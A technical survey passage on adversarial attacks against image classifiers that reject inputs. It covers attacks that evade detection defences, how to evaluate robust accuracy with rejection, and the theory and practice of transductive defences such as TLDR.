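Even a well-scaled joint loss can fail, because the change that best fools the classifier may also make the detector more likely to reject the image. Suppose an image has only two values, the direction a = (1, 0) raises the classification loss fastest, and b = (−0.8, 0.6) lowers the detector's rejection score fastest. A step along a + b = (0.2, 0.6) does both. Halving the weight on b gives a step that raises the rejection score, and doubling it gives one that moves the image back towards its correct label. The best weight can also change at every step.

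The attack in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) avoids the weight by working on one goal at a time. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), a paper on training detectors on attacked images, describes the rule for choosing the goal. The attacker takes a step to fool the classifier while it still gives the correct label, and takes a step to evade the detector when it flags the image.

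To keep one step from undoing the other, the attacker removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. For a step against the classifier, this gives

u = a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b

In the example, u = (0.36, 0.48). This direction is perpendicular to b, so a small step along it leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. The step also raises the classification loss about twice as fast as a step of the same length along a + b. Both directions change as the image changes, so the attacker recomputes them at each step.

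Bryniarski and colleagues used this method to reduce the accuracy of four leading detection defences to 0%, and the detectors flagged none of the altered images.

### A loss for classifiers that reject near a boundary

These methods need a detector whose score changes gradually with the input. A consistency check such as CPR, which rejects an input if it finds a different label within the rejection radius s, has no such score. Palumbo and colleagues designed a loss for this case, which the attacker tries to make as large as possible:

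L_REJ(z, y) = L_CE(h(z), y) + λ · ‖z − p(z)‖

p(z) = the point z′ within s of z that has the highest L_DB(z′)

L_DB(z′) = (second-highest probability at z′) − (highest probability at z′)

- L_CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. It grows as the network h gives less probability to the correct label y.
- L_DB measures how close a point is to a boundary between labels. It is zero where the top two labels tie and negative everywhere else.
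- p(z) is therefore the point within the classifier's search range that comes closest to a tie.
- ‖z − p(z)‖ is the distance to that point. If a boundary is within reach, p(z) lies on it and the distance is usually less than s. As z moves away from the boundary, the distance grows until it reaches its maximum, s, where the boundary is only just within reach.
- λ sets the weight of the distance term. Palumbo and colleagues use 1 and found that the exact value matters little.

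On the line, s is 4 and the boundary is at 5. At an input of 6, p(z) is 5 and the distance is 1. The distance is 3 at an input of 8 and stays at 4 from 9 onwards. The term therefore leads the attacker from the boundary at 5 to the first wrongly accepted input at 9.

Before the input crosses the boundary, the same term would hinder the attack. At an input of 3, the distance to the boundary is 2, and the attacker could increase it by moving back towards the clean input at 0. Palumbo and colleagues therefore set λ to zero while the network gives the correct label.

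Another difficulty is that p(z) comes from a search, so it has no simple derivative. The attack treats p(z) as fixed during each step and then searches again. Differentiating through the search took far more computation and did not improve the attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack takes 100 steps, each with a ten-step search, so one run needs about 1,000 extra gradient computations per image.

Palumbo and colleagues compared attacks using one fixed classifier per dataset, a network trained on attacked images with a consistency check added. The radius was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on handwritten digits.

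| Attack | Robust accuracy with rejection, CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 59.2% | 98.0% |
| Gradient attack on cross-entropy alone | 52.4% | 97.7% |
| Rejection-aware loss, with cross-entropy in place of L_DB | 47.0% | 97.4% |
| Rejection-aware loss | 45.8% | 97.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the same classifier's measured robustness falls by 13.4 points from the first row to the last. AutoAttack is the weakest of the four attacks. Most of the improvement over plain cross-entropy comes from adding a distance term, since the two versions of that term differ by only 1.2 points. On the digits, all four attacks give nearly the same result, so a tester who used only digits would not have noticed the problem.

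They also tried an attack that, for each wrong label, looks for a point whose whole neighbourhood gets that label. Such a point is exactly what the attacker needs, but they report that the rejection-aware loss can do significantly better.

### Attacks on CPR

Chen and colleagues attacked their own defence, CPR, by putting its search into the objective. Let T(z) be the point where CPR's search from z ends. CPR accepts z if the network gives z and T(z) the same label. For each wrong label j, the attack looks for the z within ε that maximizes

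log hⱼ(z) + log hⱼ(T(z))

where hⱼ is the probability of label j. The sum is high only if the network confidently gives the same wrong label to both points. The attacker repeats this for every wrong label and keeps the best result.

T(z) is the result of ten gradient steps, so it has no usable derivative either. The attack runs the full search to compute the objective, but treats T(z) as equal to z when computing the gradient. This is a reasonable approximation because on CIFAR-10 the two points differ by at most 1.4/255 in each colour value.

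Chen and colleagues also ran a simpler attack that leaves out the second term and searches only for confident wrong answers. They ran each attack for 200 steps, with five random starts and three step sizes. With nine wrong labels, this is up to 27,000 steps per image. An image counts as a failure if any attack succeeds on it.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CPR's robust accuracy with rejection is 60.7% under AutoAttack, 57.5% under the simpler attack, and 57.4% under the full attack. The last two figures differ by only one of the 1,000 test images, probably because confident wrong answers tend to lie far from any boundary, where CPR accepts them anyway. All the attacks together give 56.7%, so each attack missed some failures that another found.

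The ensemble did not include the rejection-aware loss of Palumbo and colleagues, so CPR's true figure may be lower still. Their 45.8% is for a different network, so it does not show how much lower CPR's figure would be.

Measuring how often a classifier rejects slightly altered images requires another kind of attack that tries to cause a rejection. Chen and colleagues wrote three such attacks for CPR. One lowers the network's confidence at z, another lowers it at both z and T(z), and the third looks for a label that is likely at z but unlikely at T(z). The table shows CPR's accuracy on handwritten digits when any rejection within a radius of 0.3 counts as an error.

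| Attack | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence at z | 50.9% | 7.6% |
| Low confidence at z and T(z) | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| Disagreement between z and T(z) | 65.8% | 0.4% |

The disagreement attack is the strongest on one network and the weakest on the other. On the network where it is weakest, a tester who used only this attack would have reported 65.8%, although the true figure is at most 12.3%.

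More computation does not make up for a poor objective. CCAT's designers had tested it with a gradient attack that shortens its steps when they stop helping. Chen and colleagues ran that attack with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, and compared it with their own simpler attack, which uses 200 steps and five restarts but targets each wrong label separately.

| Dataset | Radius | CCAT under the earlier attack | CCAT under the newer attack |
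|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

### The record of broken detectors

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors from seven papers. Six of the detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a strong attack that ignored the detector. Against attacks designed for them, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

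Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, so they measured robustness by the average Euclidean distance the attacker needed, not at a fixed radius. The table gives four of their results.

| Detector | Dataset | Result when the attack ignores it | Distance needed without the detector | Distance needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" label | Handwritten digits | catches 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
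| A separate network that sees the image | Handwritten digits | catches 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A separate network that sees inner layers | CIFAR-10 | catches 81%, rejects 28% of clean images | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| A test of how typical the inner values are | Handwritten digits | catches attacks | 2.05 | 3.81 |

The attacks on the first two detectors succeeded on every image. Only the change of 3.81 was large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the altered images looked the same as the originals, whichever detector was attacked.

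Testing against weak attacks had misled many of the designers about how well their detectors worked. The detector that reads inner layers caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks, but it caught only 81% of those from the stronger attack and rejected 28% of clean images. Another detector, which combined several tests on the network's inner values, had to reject 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images to catch the stronger attack.

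Other detectors relied on peculiarities of the digit images. One used the fact that altered digits differ from clean ones in certain rarely used patterns of pixels. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the image, which is almost always black in a clean digit and slightly grey in an altered one. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the detector could not tell altered photographs from clean ones. The test of typical inner values also failed on CIFAR-10, where it rated 80% of altered images as more typical than their originals.

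Keeping the detector secret did not help much. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the classifier with the extra label, on different images, and attacked the copy. The altered images fooled the original 98% of the time, the same rate as for an undefended network, with changes only 4% larger.

After this, more designers began to test their detectors with adaptive attacks, but many of those attacks were too weak. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry re-examined thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and defeated all of them. Several were detectors, including the one by Roth and colleagues, and most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. A year later, Bryniarski and colleagues defeated four more detection defences.

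The most recent tests give similar results for older methods. In 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four kinds of detector, two that use the classifier's outputs and two that use its inner values. They aimed each attack at that detector's score. On three datasets at 8/255, between 97% and 100% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. On CIFAR-10, all four detectors had an AUC below 4%, where guessing would give 50%, so they nearly always scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

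Their own verifier stops far more of these attacks, letting through about 51% on STL-10 photographs. Nearly all the improvement comes from training the verifier on attacks that target it. Without that training, the share of CIFAR-10 attacks that got through rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. These results come from the designers' own attacks.

### Attacks from the conversion proofs

The proof of the first conversion also gives a method of attack. Tramèr shows that any mistake the built classifier f makes within ε/2 of a clean input x can be traced to a failure of the rejecting classifier g within ε of x. Unless g rejects x itself, that failure is a successful attack on g, using either the input that f mislabelled or the accepted point whose label f copied.

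On the line with ε = 10, a tester can start from 0 and move the input to 4. g rejects 4, so f searches from −1 to 9. If the search returns 9, f gives the wrong answer, B, and the tester has found an input at distance 9 from 0 that g accepts and mislabels.

As a practical attack, this means moving the image partway, then searching from there for a point that g accepts, and checking its label. For distances such as L∞ and L2, this approach can reach any successful attack within ε of x. If g accepts and mislabels some x′ in that range, the point halfway between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both, so a search from there can reach x′. The search should prefer points that g mislabels, since f might otherwise return a correctly labelled point.

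With neural networks the search is inexact, but any wrongly labelled point it finds is still a real failure of g, which the tester can confirm by running g on that point once. An empty search proves nothing, and if g accepts x, which is within reach, then the search missed x.

The reverse conversion helps to explain why an attack on a consistency check succeeded. Suppose CPR accepts z with a wrong label. The tester moves from z towards the clean image by the rejection radius s and checks the underlying network's label there. If the label differs from the one at z, CPR's search missed a label change within distance s, and a better search could fix the failure. If it is the same wrong label, the network itself is not robust at this smaller distance from the clean image and needs to be made more robust. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and s of about 1.4/255, the tester checks a point at most 6.6/255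 from the clean image.

### What a credible evaluation reports

A reader who wants to judge a measured robust accuracy with rejection should look for the following.

- The rejection threshold, which the designers should fix on separate clean data before they run any attack. Otherwise they can tune it to the attacks they happened to use. Chen and colleagues set theirs on 1,000 held-out images.
- The share of all clean images that the classifier rejects at that threshold, counted as failures. For CPR on CIFAR-10 this was 9.57%, well above the 5% target, because the target ignores images that the network mislabels.
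- The result for each attack objective, and for all of them combined image by image. At least one objective should include the actual rejection rule. The report should also give the number of steps, the step sizes and the number of restarts.
- Results at several radii, including an unlimited one. With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace any image with one from another class that the classifier accepts. The true robust accuracy with rejection is then zero for any classifier that accepts inputs under at least two labels. If an attack leaves it well above zero, the attack is missing failures that must exist.

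A smaller increase in the radius can also expose a weak attack. When the radius on SVHN doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, CCAT's measured robustness fell from 45.3% to 9.1% under the newer attack, but by less than two points under the earlier one. That small drop could have been mistaken for evidence of a very robust detector. Measured accuracy that rises with the radius is a clearer sign of a weak attack, since the true accuracy cannot rise.

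Another warning sign is an adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one. On handwritten digits, the simpler attack by Chen and colleagues left one CPR network with 97.8%, while AutoAttack left it with 97.6%. They also used other attacks, and the full objective lowered the figure to 96.1%. If a paper has only one adaptive attack and AutoAttack beats it, the adaptive attack probably needs more work.

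Results for only one metric or one simple dataset are also weak evidence. Nearly every successful attack on CIFAR-10 gets past the verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far at a Euclidean radius of 3.0. The L∞ results alone would not reveal this, although the Euclidean radius also allows larger changes overall.

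## When the learner sees the test batch

So far, the attacker has faced a classifier that was already trained. A transductive learner sees the whole test batch before labelling it. This gives it extra information, because each altered input shows roughly where the clean one was.

With perturbations of bounded size, the attacker and the learner act in this order.

1. The learner has n labelled training examples.
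2. The attacker takes n clean test inputs and moves each by at most ε. The attacker knows the training data, the correct labels and the learner's method.
3. The learner receives the altered inputs without labels and labels them all.

The learner's error is the share of the batch it mislabels under the attacker's most damaging choice. Below, a fixed classifier is one whose training ends before the batch arrives.

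### A learner that uses the altered inputs

A simple learner of this kind comes from Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*. It searches a chosen class of classifiers for one that meets two demands:

- it gives the correct label everywhere within ε of each training example;
- it gives a single label, whichever that is, everywhere within ε of each test input received.

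The learner then labels the batch with any classifier that passes.

The second demand needs no test labels. The clean version of each test input lies within ε of the altered one, so the classifier must give both the same label. It therefore makes exactly as many mistakes on the attacker's altered batch as it would on the clean one.

That leaves an ordinary learning problem about clean examples. Pool the n training and n test examples and split them at random into two halves. If a classifier mislabels s examples in the pool, the chance that all s land in the test half is at most 2⁻ˢ. A class with VC dimension v can label the 2n examples in at most about (2n)ᵛ ways. So the chance that any of these labelings is perfect on the training half and wrong on more than a share η of the test half is at most (2n)ᵛ · 2^(−ηn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for η gives the bound. With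 probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (v · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n

The attacker can influence the learner's final labeling, but the list already includes every possible labeling, so the bound covers all alterations at once. It also holds if the attacker has moved the training examples by up to ε.

For a class with VC dimension 20, 10,000 training examples and δ = 1%, the bound is 2.9%. The best known bound for fixed classifiers has 2ᵛ in place of v. Here 2ᵛ is about a million, so that bound gives no useful guarantee until the training set has well over a million examples. The method behind it is also far too slow to run. Nobody has shown that fixed classifiers need so many examples, so the gap between the bounds may partly reflect the limits of current proofs. Neither bound is very informative for neural networks, whose VC dimension is typically larger than their training sets.

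### The price is twice the radius

The learner can fail to find a classifier that meets both demands. An altered input may lie ε away from the clean one, and the classifier has to give the same label for another ε beyond that. The search is guaranteed to succeed against every attack only if the class contains a classifier that is robust at 2ε.

The line from the earlier examples shows the drawback of this. The clean inputs are 0, with label A, and 10, with label B, and each classifier in the class switches from A to B at some point. For ε = 2, the attacker might move the inputs to 2 and 8. The learner then needs a classifier with one label from 0 to 4 and one label from 6 to 10, and a switch at 5 works. For ε = 3, the attacker can move the inputs to 3 and 7, so the classifier must have one label from 0 to 6 and one from 4 to 10. These ranges overlap, so no classifier that labels the training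 examples correctly meets both requirements. A fixed classifier that switches at 5 would still label both altered inputs correctly for any ε below 5, whereas the transductive learner has a guarantee only for ε below 2.5.

If no classifier in the class is perfect at 2ε, the learner picks the one that violates the two demands least. With enough data, its error is at most about twice the lowest robust error in the class at 2ε. For example, if the lowest robust error is 20%, the learner's error is at most about 40%.

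Montasser and colleagues note that a classifier robust at ε is not enough for their learner, and they leave open whether it could be enough for a better one. For some classes of VC dimension 1, there are data on which some classifier has zero robust error at ε but every classifier has a robust error of 100% at 2ε.

### Why the learner cannot be turned into a fixed classifier

Without an attacker, seeing the test batch makes almost no difference to how many examples a learner needs, because a good transductive learner can be converted into a fixed classifier. When a new input arrives, the classifier sets aside half the training examples, removes their labels, inserts the new input among them at random, and gives the learner the result as its test batch. The new input is then a typical member of the batch, so the chance of mislabeling it equals the learner's average error.

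This argument fails under attack. The guarantee covers the average error over a batch, but an attacker who alters a single input cares only about that one. For example, a learner might mislabel an input whenever it is the only altered one in a batch of 1,000, and make no other mistakes. Its worst-case error would be 0.1%. The fixed classifier built from it would receive each altered input among 999 clean ones and mislabel it every time, so its robust error would be 100%.

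Altering the other 999 inputs as well would make the batch typical again, but the defender doesn't know how the attacker would have altered them. Montasser and colleagues attribute the advantage of the transductive setting to the fact that the attacker has to commit to alterations that do damage across the whole batch, and the learner sees all of them before it answers.

The opposite direction still works, because a fixed classifier can label a batch one input at a time, and its error on the batch is on average no higher than its robust error.

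### Rejecting at a third of the radius

*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the paper that introduced the rejection-aware loss, adds a reject option to Montasser and colleagues' learner. It uses the rule from Tramèr's second conversion, which rejects an input if the label changes nearby. The theorem gives the same error bound, linear in the VC dimension, but requires only a classifier that is robust at 2ε/3.

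In this setting, a rejection counts as an error only if the attacker left the input unaltered. A transductive learner produces outputs only for the inputs it receives, so when an input has been altered, there is no output for the clean version to check.

For each test input, let x be the clean version and z the version the learner receives. Let p be the point a third of the way from x to z, and q the point two thirds of the way. For example, if the attacker moves an input from 0 to 6, p is 2 and q is 4. Suppose the learner has a classifier h that is correct everywhere within ε/3 of each training example and gives a single label everywhere within ε/3 of each p. The proof has three steps.

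- The points p are themselves a batch of altered inputs, each within ε/3 of a clean one. Montasser and colleagues' theorem, applied at radius ε/3, therefore bounds the share of them that h mislabels. Such an h exists if some classifier in the class is robust at twice that radius, 2ε/3.
- The rejection rule refuses z if h's label changes anywhere within ε/3 of z. If it accepts z, then z and q have the same label, because q is within ε/3 of z. But q is also within ε/3 of p, so it has the same label as p. An accepted label can thus be wrong only if h mislabels p.
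- If the attacker left the input alone, x, p and z are the same point. The label does not change within ε/3 of it, so the rule accepts it, and the answer is wrong only if h mislabels p.

Every error on a received input implies an error of h on the corresponding p, so the bound for the points p also applies to the batch.

A rejection radius of ε/2 doubles the robustness of a fixed classifier, but that result doesn't carry over to this setting. Tramèr's theorem requires h to be correct everywhere within ε/2 of the clean input, whereas the learner controls h only around one point per input, and the attacker's choice of z determines where that point is.

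The best choice for a is ε/3, as the following calculation shows. Suppose p can be up to a distance a from x, h gives one label within a of p, and the rejection radius is s. The rule must accept clean inputs, which requires s ≤ a. The regions around p and z must also meet, even when the attacker has used the full radius, which requires a + s ≥ ε − a. Together these give a ≥ ε/3. The theorem needs a classifier robust at 2a, so the smallest a places the weakest requirement on the class. With a = ε/2, the argument would need a classifier robust at ε, and rejection would be unnecessary because h would already give z the same label as p.

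### When the learner finds no classifier

The proof assumes that the learner has a suitable h, but the learner sees only z. Without x, it cannot determine p, which could be anywhere within 2ε/3 of z. To be safe, it has to require a single label within ε/3 of every such point, which amounts to a single label within ε of z. Montasser and colleagues' learner has the same requirement for test inputs. The search is therefore guaranteed to succeed only under the old condition that some classifier is robust at 2ε. If the search fails, the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

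This removes more of the improvement than it may seem. A classifier that keeps its label within ε of every input in the batch also keeps it within ε/3, so the rejection rule never rejects anything in the batch. The original proof by Montasser and colleagues uses the classifier robust at 2ε only to guarantee that the search succeeds, so whenever their learner finds a classifier, the bound holds even if no classifier is robust at 2ε.

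The published theorem has a second route that actually uses rejection. The learner collects every classifier that is suitable for some possible position of the points p. If it finds exactly one, that classifier must be the right one, so the learner can use it.

Palumbo and colleagues give an example in which this helps. The clean inputs are −1 and 1, with different labels, the attacker can move each by less than 1.5, and the classifiers in the class can switch labels only at whole numbers. Only the classifier that switches at 0 is correct within 0.5 of both training inputs, so the learner uses it and rejects everything within 0.5 of 0. An attacker who starts from −1 cannot reach 0.5, so the learner makes no errors. A learner that had to label every input would do no better than chance, because the attacker can move every input to 0.

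The table compares the conditions for the four kinds of guarantee. The last column gives the values of ε for which each condition holds on the line with clean inputs at 0 and 10.

| Learner | What must exist | How the error bound depends on VC dimension | On the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, always answers | ordinary classifier robust at ε | exponential | below 5 |
| Fixed, can reject | rejecting classifier robust at ε | exponential | below 10 |
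| Transductive, always answers | ordinary classifier robust at 2ε | linear | below 2.5 |
| Transductive, can reject | ordinary classifier robust at 2ε/3 | linear | below 7.5 |
| The same, with a search certain to succeed | ordinary classifier robust at 2ε | linear | below 2.5 |

A rejecting classifier robust at ε is about as hard to obtain as an ordinary one robust at ε/2, so the second row places the weakest requirement on the data. A transductive learner requires a stricter condition but needs far fewer examples.

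### TLDR, the practical version

For neural networks, Palumbo and colleagues replaced the exact search with training. They call the method TLDR, for "transductive learning defense with rejection". When a batch arrives, TLDR trains a new network to minimize

average over training images of [ L(x, y) + max L(x′, y) ] + λ · average over the batch of [ max L(z′, h(z)) ]

Here L is the usual classification loss, and each maximum runs over all points within ε of the image. The first part trains the network on clean and attacked images. The second part corresponds to the requirement on test inputs and penalizes the network if an attack can change its current label for an image in the batch. TLDR omits the second part for the first half of training, so that the network's labels are reasonable before it is trained to keep them unchanged under attack. It then gives the second part 15% of the total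 weight.

The finished network labels the batch, and a gradient search like CPR's rejects any image whose label changes nearby. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the search extends to 2/255, a quarter of ε rather than the third used in the theorem. Palumbo and colleagues chose this value because it worked best for fixed classifiers on handwritten digits, and they report that the exact distance matters little.

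The trained network isn't guaranteed to meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem motivates TLDR but doesn't prove that it works. TLDR also takes up to twice as long as the usual training on attacked images, and it must be repeated for every batch. It therefore suits users who can wait for results and have large test batches, ideally about as large as the training set.

### Attacking a network that does not exist yet

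An attacker facing TLDR must alter the inputs before the learner trains the network that will classify them, and the alterations affect what the network learns. The attacker can train a copy, but the real learner uses fresh random numbers after the batch arrives, so its weights will differ from the copy's.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, first tried the obvious approach. They trained a copy on the current batch, altered the batch to fool that copy, trained a new copy on the result, and so on. This was weak, because each new batch fooled only the previous network and the learner then adapted to it. Their Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) keeps all the copies:

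1. Alter the clean batch to fool an initial network.
2. Run the learner's training on the altered batch to get a new copy.
3. Alter the clean batch again, this time to fool every copy so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then submit the batch that did the most damage to the network trained on it.

*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) gives two versions of step 3. One maximizes the average loss over the copies, and the other maximizes the lowest loss among them, so it succeeds only if it fools every copy.

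Earlier defences proved less robust under GMSA than first reported. DENT, for example, adjusts a network's normalization layers to each batch. In its original evaluation, it made strong networks more than 20 points more robust on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Under GMSA, the improvement was less than three points, and even that result assumes that test inputs reach the defender in their natural order. DENT fails completely if the attacker can hold inputs back and choose which ones to send together.

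To attack TLDR, Palumbo and colleagues gave GMSA the rejection-aware loss and let it choose whether to submit the altered or the clean version of each image. Submitting the clean version is sometimes better for the attacker because rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error. The attack counts how many of the earlier copies fail on each version and submits the one with more failures.

| Attack on TLDR, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy with rejection |
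|---|---|
| GMSA, ordinary classification loss | 85.3% |
| Gradient attack on a copy, ordinary loss | 79.4% |
| Gradient attack on a copy, rejection-aware loss | 78.1% |
| AutoAttack on a copy | 75.6% |
| GMSA, rejection-aware loss | 73.9% |

GMSA with the ordinary loss is the weakest attack in the table, so training many copies helps little if the attack ignores the rejection rule. AutoAttack comes within two points of the strongest attack even though it accounts for neither the rejection rule nor the retraining, which is a reason to suspect that an even stronger attack exists.

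A tester cannot combine the five attacks by choosing the most effective one for each image, as they could with a fixed classifier, because TLDR would train a new network on the combined batch.

### How well TLDR does

The next table compares TLDR with other methods, each under the strongest attack that Palumbo and colleagues report for it. The radius is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on handwritten digits. RMC adapts its network to each test input, using similar training images. TADV retrains on attacked images and the test batch with fresh random numbers, as TLDR does, but cannot reject. Goldwasser and colleagues designed URejectron to defend against attackers who may submit any input.

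| Method | Sees the batch | Can reject | CIFAR-10 | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images | no | no | 44.8% | 89.7% |
| The same, with a rejection check | no | yes | 63.4% | 96.8% |
| RMC | yes | no | 39.6% | 58.8% |
| TADV | yes | no | 54.1% | 94.3% |
| URejectron | yes | yes | 14.5% | 72.1% |
| TLDR | yes | yes | 73.9% | 97.2% |

On CIFAR-10, TLDR's robust accuracy is almost 20 points higher than that of the best method that sees the test batch but cannot reject inputs, and about ten points higher than that of the method that can reject inputs but does not see the batch. TLDR rejects 20.8% of the attacked batch. URejectron's robust accuracy of 14.5% comes from a setting that rejects nothing, because every other setting left it with almost no robust accuracy.

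These results are for ResNet-20, a small network. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, TLDR reaches 81.6% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it reaches 57.9%, while the best ordinary network available for comparison reaches 42.7%. Ordinary networks have since caught up with the ResNet-20 version of TLDR on CIFAR-10. The best one reaches 74.97% at the same radius without rejecting any inputs or retraining for each batch.

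The rejection-only figure of 63.4% is uncertain. When Palumbo and colleagues compared different attacks, they measured only 45.8% for a network that they describe in the same terms and attacked with the same loss. Their results for a network trained at a radius of 4/255 also test Tramèr's second theorem. Its robust accuracy is 56.4% at 4/255 without the rejection check and the same at 8/255 with it. The corresponding figures are 60.2% and 60.1% for the larger network, and both are 30.7% on CIFAR-100. In these tests, a quick gradient search was enough to double the radius, as the theorem guarantees for an exact search.

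### Where the improvement comes from

In the first version of the paper, Palumbo and colleagues removed TLDR's two components in turn and attacked each variant with GMSA.

| Trains on the test batch | Can reject | CIFAR-10 | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 73.9% | 96.7% |
| no | yes | 72.5% | 97.5% |
| yes | no | 51.6% | 90.0% |
| no | no | 51.6% | 93.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the option to reject adds about 22 points. Training on the test batch, which is what makes TLDR transductive, contributes very little. It adds 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 if the network can reject and nothing if it can't, and it lowers the score on digits.

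The variant in the second row ignores the test batch and rejects inputs near decision boundaries, like the rejection-only method in the earlier table, but it scores 72.5% where that method scored 63.4%. This is probably because its network is trained after the batch arrives, so the attacker has to work with copies of it, whereas the attacker knows the weights of a fixed classifier. Chen, Wu and colleagues had already found that retraining with fresh random numbers made a network considerably more robust to all their attacks, a result they called somewhat surprising. If this explanation is right, much of TLDR's lead over fixed classifiers comes from hiding the final weights, and an attack whose images transfer better between networks would shrink that lead.

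The gain from rejection fits the theory better. On digits, TLDR's robust accuracy at a radius of 0.6 is 96.2% of what a transductive method without rejection achieves at 0.3. At 0.6, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A method that always answers could then do no better than chance, but one that can reject inputs can refuse the grey image.

### Does Tramèr's check apply?

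The first version of the paper also uses Tramèr's plausibility check to argue that its evaluation of TLDR is reliable. Palumbo and colleagues write that 73.9% does not exceed "the theoretical upper bound on robust accuracy of 79%". But the 79% is Tramèr's baseline for ordinary classifiers at 4/255, not a theoretical bound, and an inflated claim can also pass the check. The published version reports 81.6% for the larger network, which is above 79%, and its main text no longer mentions the 79% figure.

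The more basic difficulty is that Tramèr proved the conversion for fixed classifiers. The conversion searches for an accepted point near each rejected input, but a transductive learner gives outputs only for the points in its test batch. Replacing one input changes the batch, so the learner has to train again, and its outputs on the other inputs may change too.

A version of the conversion for whole batches follows from the definitions. Let T be a deterministic transductive learner that can reject, and let β be its worst-case error on a given clean batch X when the attacker can move each input by up to ε. We can convert T into a learner that never rejects as follows.

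1. Receive a batch Z in which each input is within ε/2 of its clean version.
2. Consider every batch W whose inputs are each within ε/2 of the corresponding inputs in Z. Run T on each one, and keep the W on which T rejects the fewest inputs.
3. Give each input in Z the label that T gives its counterpart in W. Where T rejects the counterpart, guess.

The error of this learner at radius ε/2 is at most 2β. The clean batch X is one of the batches in the search. Every rejection on X is an error, so T rejects at most a fraction β of X, and therefore at most a fraction β of the chosen W. By the triangle inequality, each input in W is within ε of its clean version, so the attacker could have submitted W to T, and T mislabels at most a fraction β of it. Even if every guess on the rejected inputs is wrong, the total error is at most 2β.

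The bound is β for fixed classifiers but 2β here, because T's rejections and its wrong labels may fall on different inputs. With 100 inputs and β = 10%, T might reject ten inputs in W and mislabel ten others.

TLDR makes random choices, but the argument can allow for that. The search compares batches by the number of inputs that T rejects on average over its random choices, and T then labels the chosen batch with fresh random numbers. If an attacker who doesn't know those numbers can cause an average error of at most β, the converted learner's average error is again at most 2β.

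The factor of two makes the check very weak. TLDR's 73.9% means an error of 26.1%, so the conversion gives a transductive learner that always answers and has a robust accuracy of at least 47.8% at 4/255. For the larger network, this lower bound is 63.2%. An ordinary classifier that labels the batch one image at a time already reaches at least 79% at that radius. A claim at 8/255 would have to exceed 89.5% to imply more than 79% at 4/255. Even then, the result would be less suspicious than for a fixed classifier, because researchers have tested few transductive learners at 4/255 and nobody knows how well the best ones could do.

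The evidence for TLDR's robustness therefore depends on how strong the attacks are, and the figures above all come from attacks created by its designers. Trying to find stronger ones takes a lot of compute, because each of GMSA's ten rounds includes a complete training run.

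## When the attacker may submit any input

The guarantees so far assume that every altered input is close to a clean one. Many real attackers ignore that limit. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues, who found in 2019 that people who post explicit images for advertising and phishing get past filters with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle over the picture. Test inputs can also change without an attacker, as when a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 is given scans of patients with COVID-19.

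If the attacker can submit any input, there may be no clean original to take the correct label from, so a fixed target function f defines the correct label for every possible input. A classifier errs if it accepts an input and gives it a different label from f. An attacker who replaces a handwritten 4 with a genuine 9 gains nothing if the classifier answers "9". Since there is no radius in this setting, ε now stands for an error rate, as it does in the papers on the subject.

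### Why no conversion exists

Suppose every training example is the number 0, with label A, and the attacker submits 7. One possible target function gives 7 the label A and another gives it B, and both fit the training data. An ordinary classifier must label 7 either A or B, and either label is wrong for one of the two functions. More training data wouldn't help, because it would only contain more copies of 0. An attacker who fills the test batch with 7s can therefore push the error to 100%. A rejecting classifier that accepts only 0 makes no errors, because it labels every clean input correctly and rejects everything else.

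So no recipe can turn every good rejecting classifier into a good ordinary one, however long it runs. Tramèr's recipe works only when the attacker started from a nearby clean input that the classifier accepts and labels correctly. A wide enough search from 7 would find 0 and copy its label, but the right label for 7 may well be different. The plausibility check fails too, because a claim that a detector copes with arbitrary inputs implies nothing about ordinary classifiers at half the radius.

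The option to reject is necessary here but not sufficient. If a classifier and its rejection rule are fixed in advance, an attacker who finds one accepted input with a wrong label can submit it repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with images of eight lower-case letters. For each letter, they took one image that the classifier mislabelled and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel in each by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. They mixed the copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network trained with a built-in option to reject, failed on the copies.

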